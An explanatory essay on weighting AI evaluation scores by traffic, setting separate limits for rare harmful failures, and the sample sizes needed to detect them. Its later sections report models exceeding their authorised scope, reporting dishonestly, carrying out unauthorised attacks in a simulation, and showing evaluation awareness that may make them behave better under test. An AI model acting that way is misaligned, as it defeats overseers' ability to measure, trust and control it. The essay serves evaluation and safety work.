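Average accuracy gives every task the same weight, but customers don't send equal numbers of each kind of request. Suppose the company's assistant scores 0.95 on support, 0.80 on summarising and 0.60 on medical questions. The equally weighted average is 0.783. If support makes up 80% of traffic, summarising 15% and medical questions 5%, the average over requests is

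0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.91

Both numbers are correct. The figure of 0.91 estimates how often a randomly chosen request gets a good answer, and 0.783 is the assistant's average score across its three functions. Neither average applies to a customer who asks only medical questions, for whom the score is 0.60.

The choice of weights can determine whether an update looks like an improvement. Suppose further training raises accuracy on support to 0.97, leaves summarising at 0.80 and lowers medical questions to 0.40. The equally weighted average falls from 0.783 to 0.723, while the traffic-weighted average rises from 0.910 to 0.916. Over a million requests, the update produces 16,000 more correct support answers and 10,000 more wrong medical ones. The update does more harm than good if a wrong medical answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrong support answer, and most people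 would surely put the ratio far higher.

The company should test enough items of every kind, whatever their share of traffic, and apply the traffic weights when it calculates the average. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 50 medical questions. At a score of 0.60, the margin of error on those would be about 14 points either way, compared with about 4 points for 500 medical questions. Weighting at that stage also lets the company recalculate the average whenever the mix changes, without rerunning the tests.

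Recorded requests make the weights more realistic, and developers have started to use them to evaluate safety as well as quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating internal traffic to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulation used more than 54,000 internal tasks, according to OpenAI. Tasks like these have the mixtures and missing labels of real work, which benchmark questions can only imitate. But OpenAI's staff may delegate different work from its customers, and are presumably less likely to attempt abuse.

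### Why rare harms need their own limit

Traffic weights make a rare failure almost invisible, which is a serious weakness. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, three stages of ordinary training raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 5.8% to 33.5% on average. If one request in 1,000 to the company's assistant were harmful, this change would lower its traffic-weighted score by less than 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart. Yet the number of harmful answers per million requests would rise from 58 to 335.

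Even if the company gives safety a larger weight, a large enough improvement on refund questions can still offset the harmful answers. A separate limit prevents this. For example, the company might decide not to release any model that gives harmful answers to more than 1% of harmful requests, whatever its other scores. The 1% is a share of harmful requests only, so the limit doesn't become easier to meet when ordinary traffic grows.

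OpenAI seems to have followed this logic when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. The gain in persistence didn't make up for the model's failures to stay within scope and report honestly, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The press reports don't give that bar in numbers.

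Some benchmarks apply a limit to each answer. On the legal benchmark that IBTimes UK describes, work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure however good the rest is. This rule suits legal work because a lawyer can't offset a made-up case with better prose.

A limit for rare failures also needs far more test items than an average does. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 90% of the time. The company would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. When a test finds no failures at all in n independent attempts, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

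3 / n

Getting no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests would be just enough to support a limit of 1%. GPT-6 Astra exceeded its scope in 0% of attempts, but if there were 100 attempts, the true rate under the same conditions could still be about 3%.

A zero rate on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI's own scope test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but a company that set a limit for only one test could release a model that fails the other.

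A model can also recognise that it is being tested. This gives it information that no customer's request contains, and it may behave better than it would in use. According to OpenAI's summary, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Withholding the task identity doesn't remove the problem, but drawing test items from recorded traffic probably reduces it. Checks on live requests after release would show whether the failure rate in use stays below the limit that the model met in testing.
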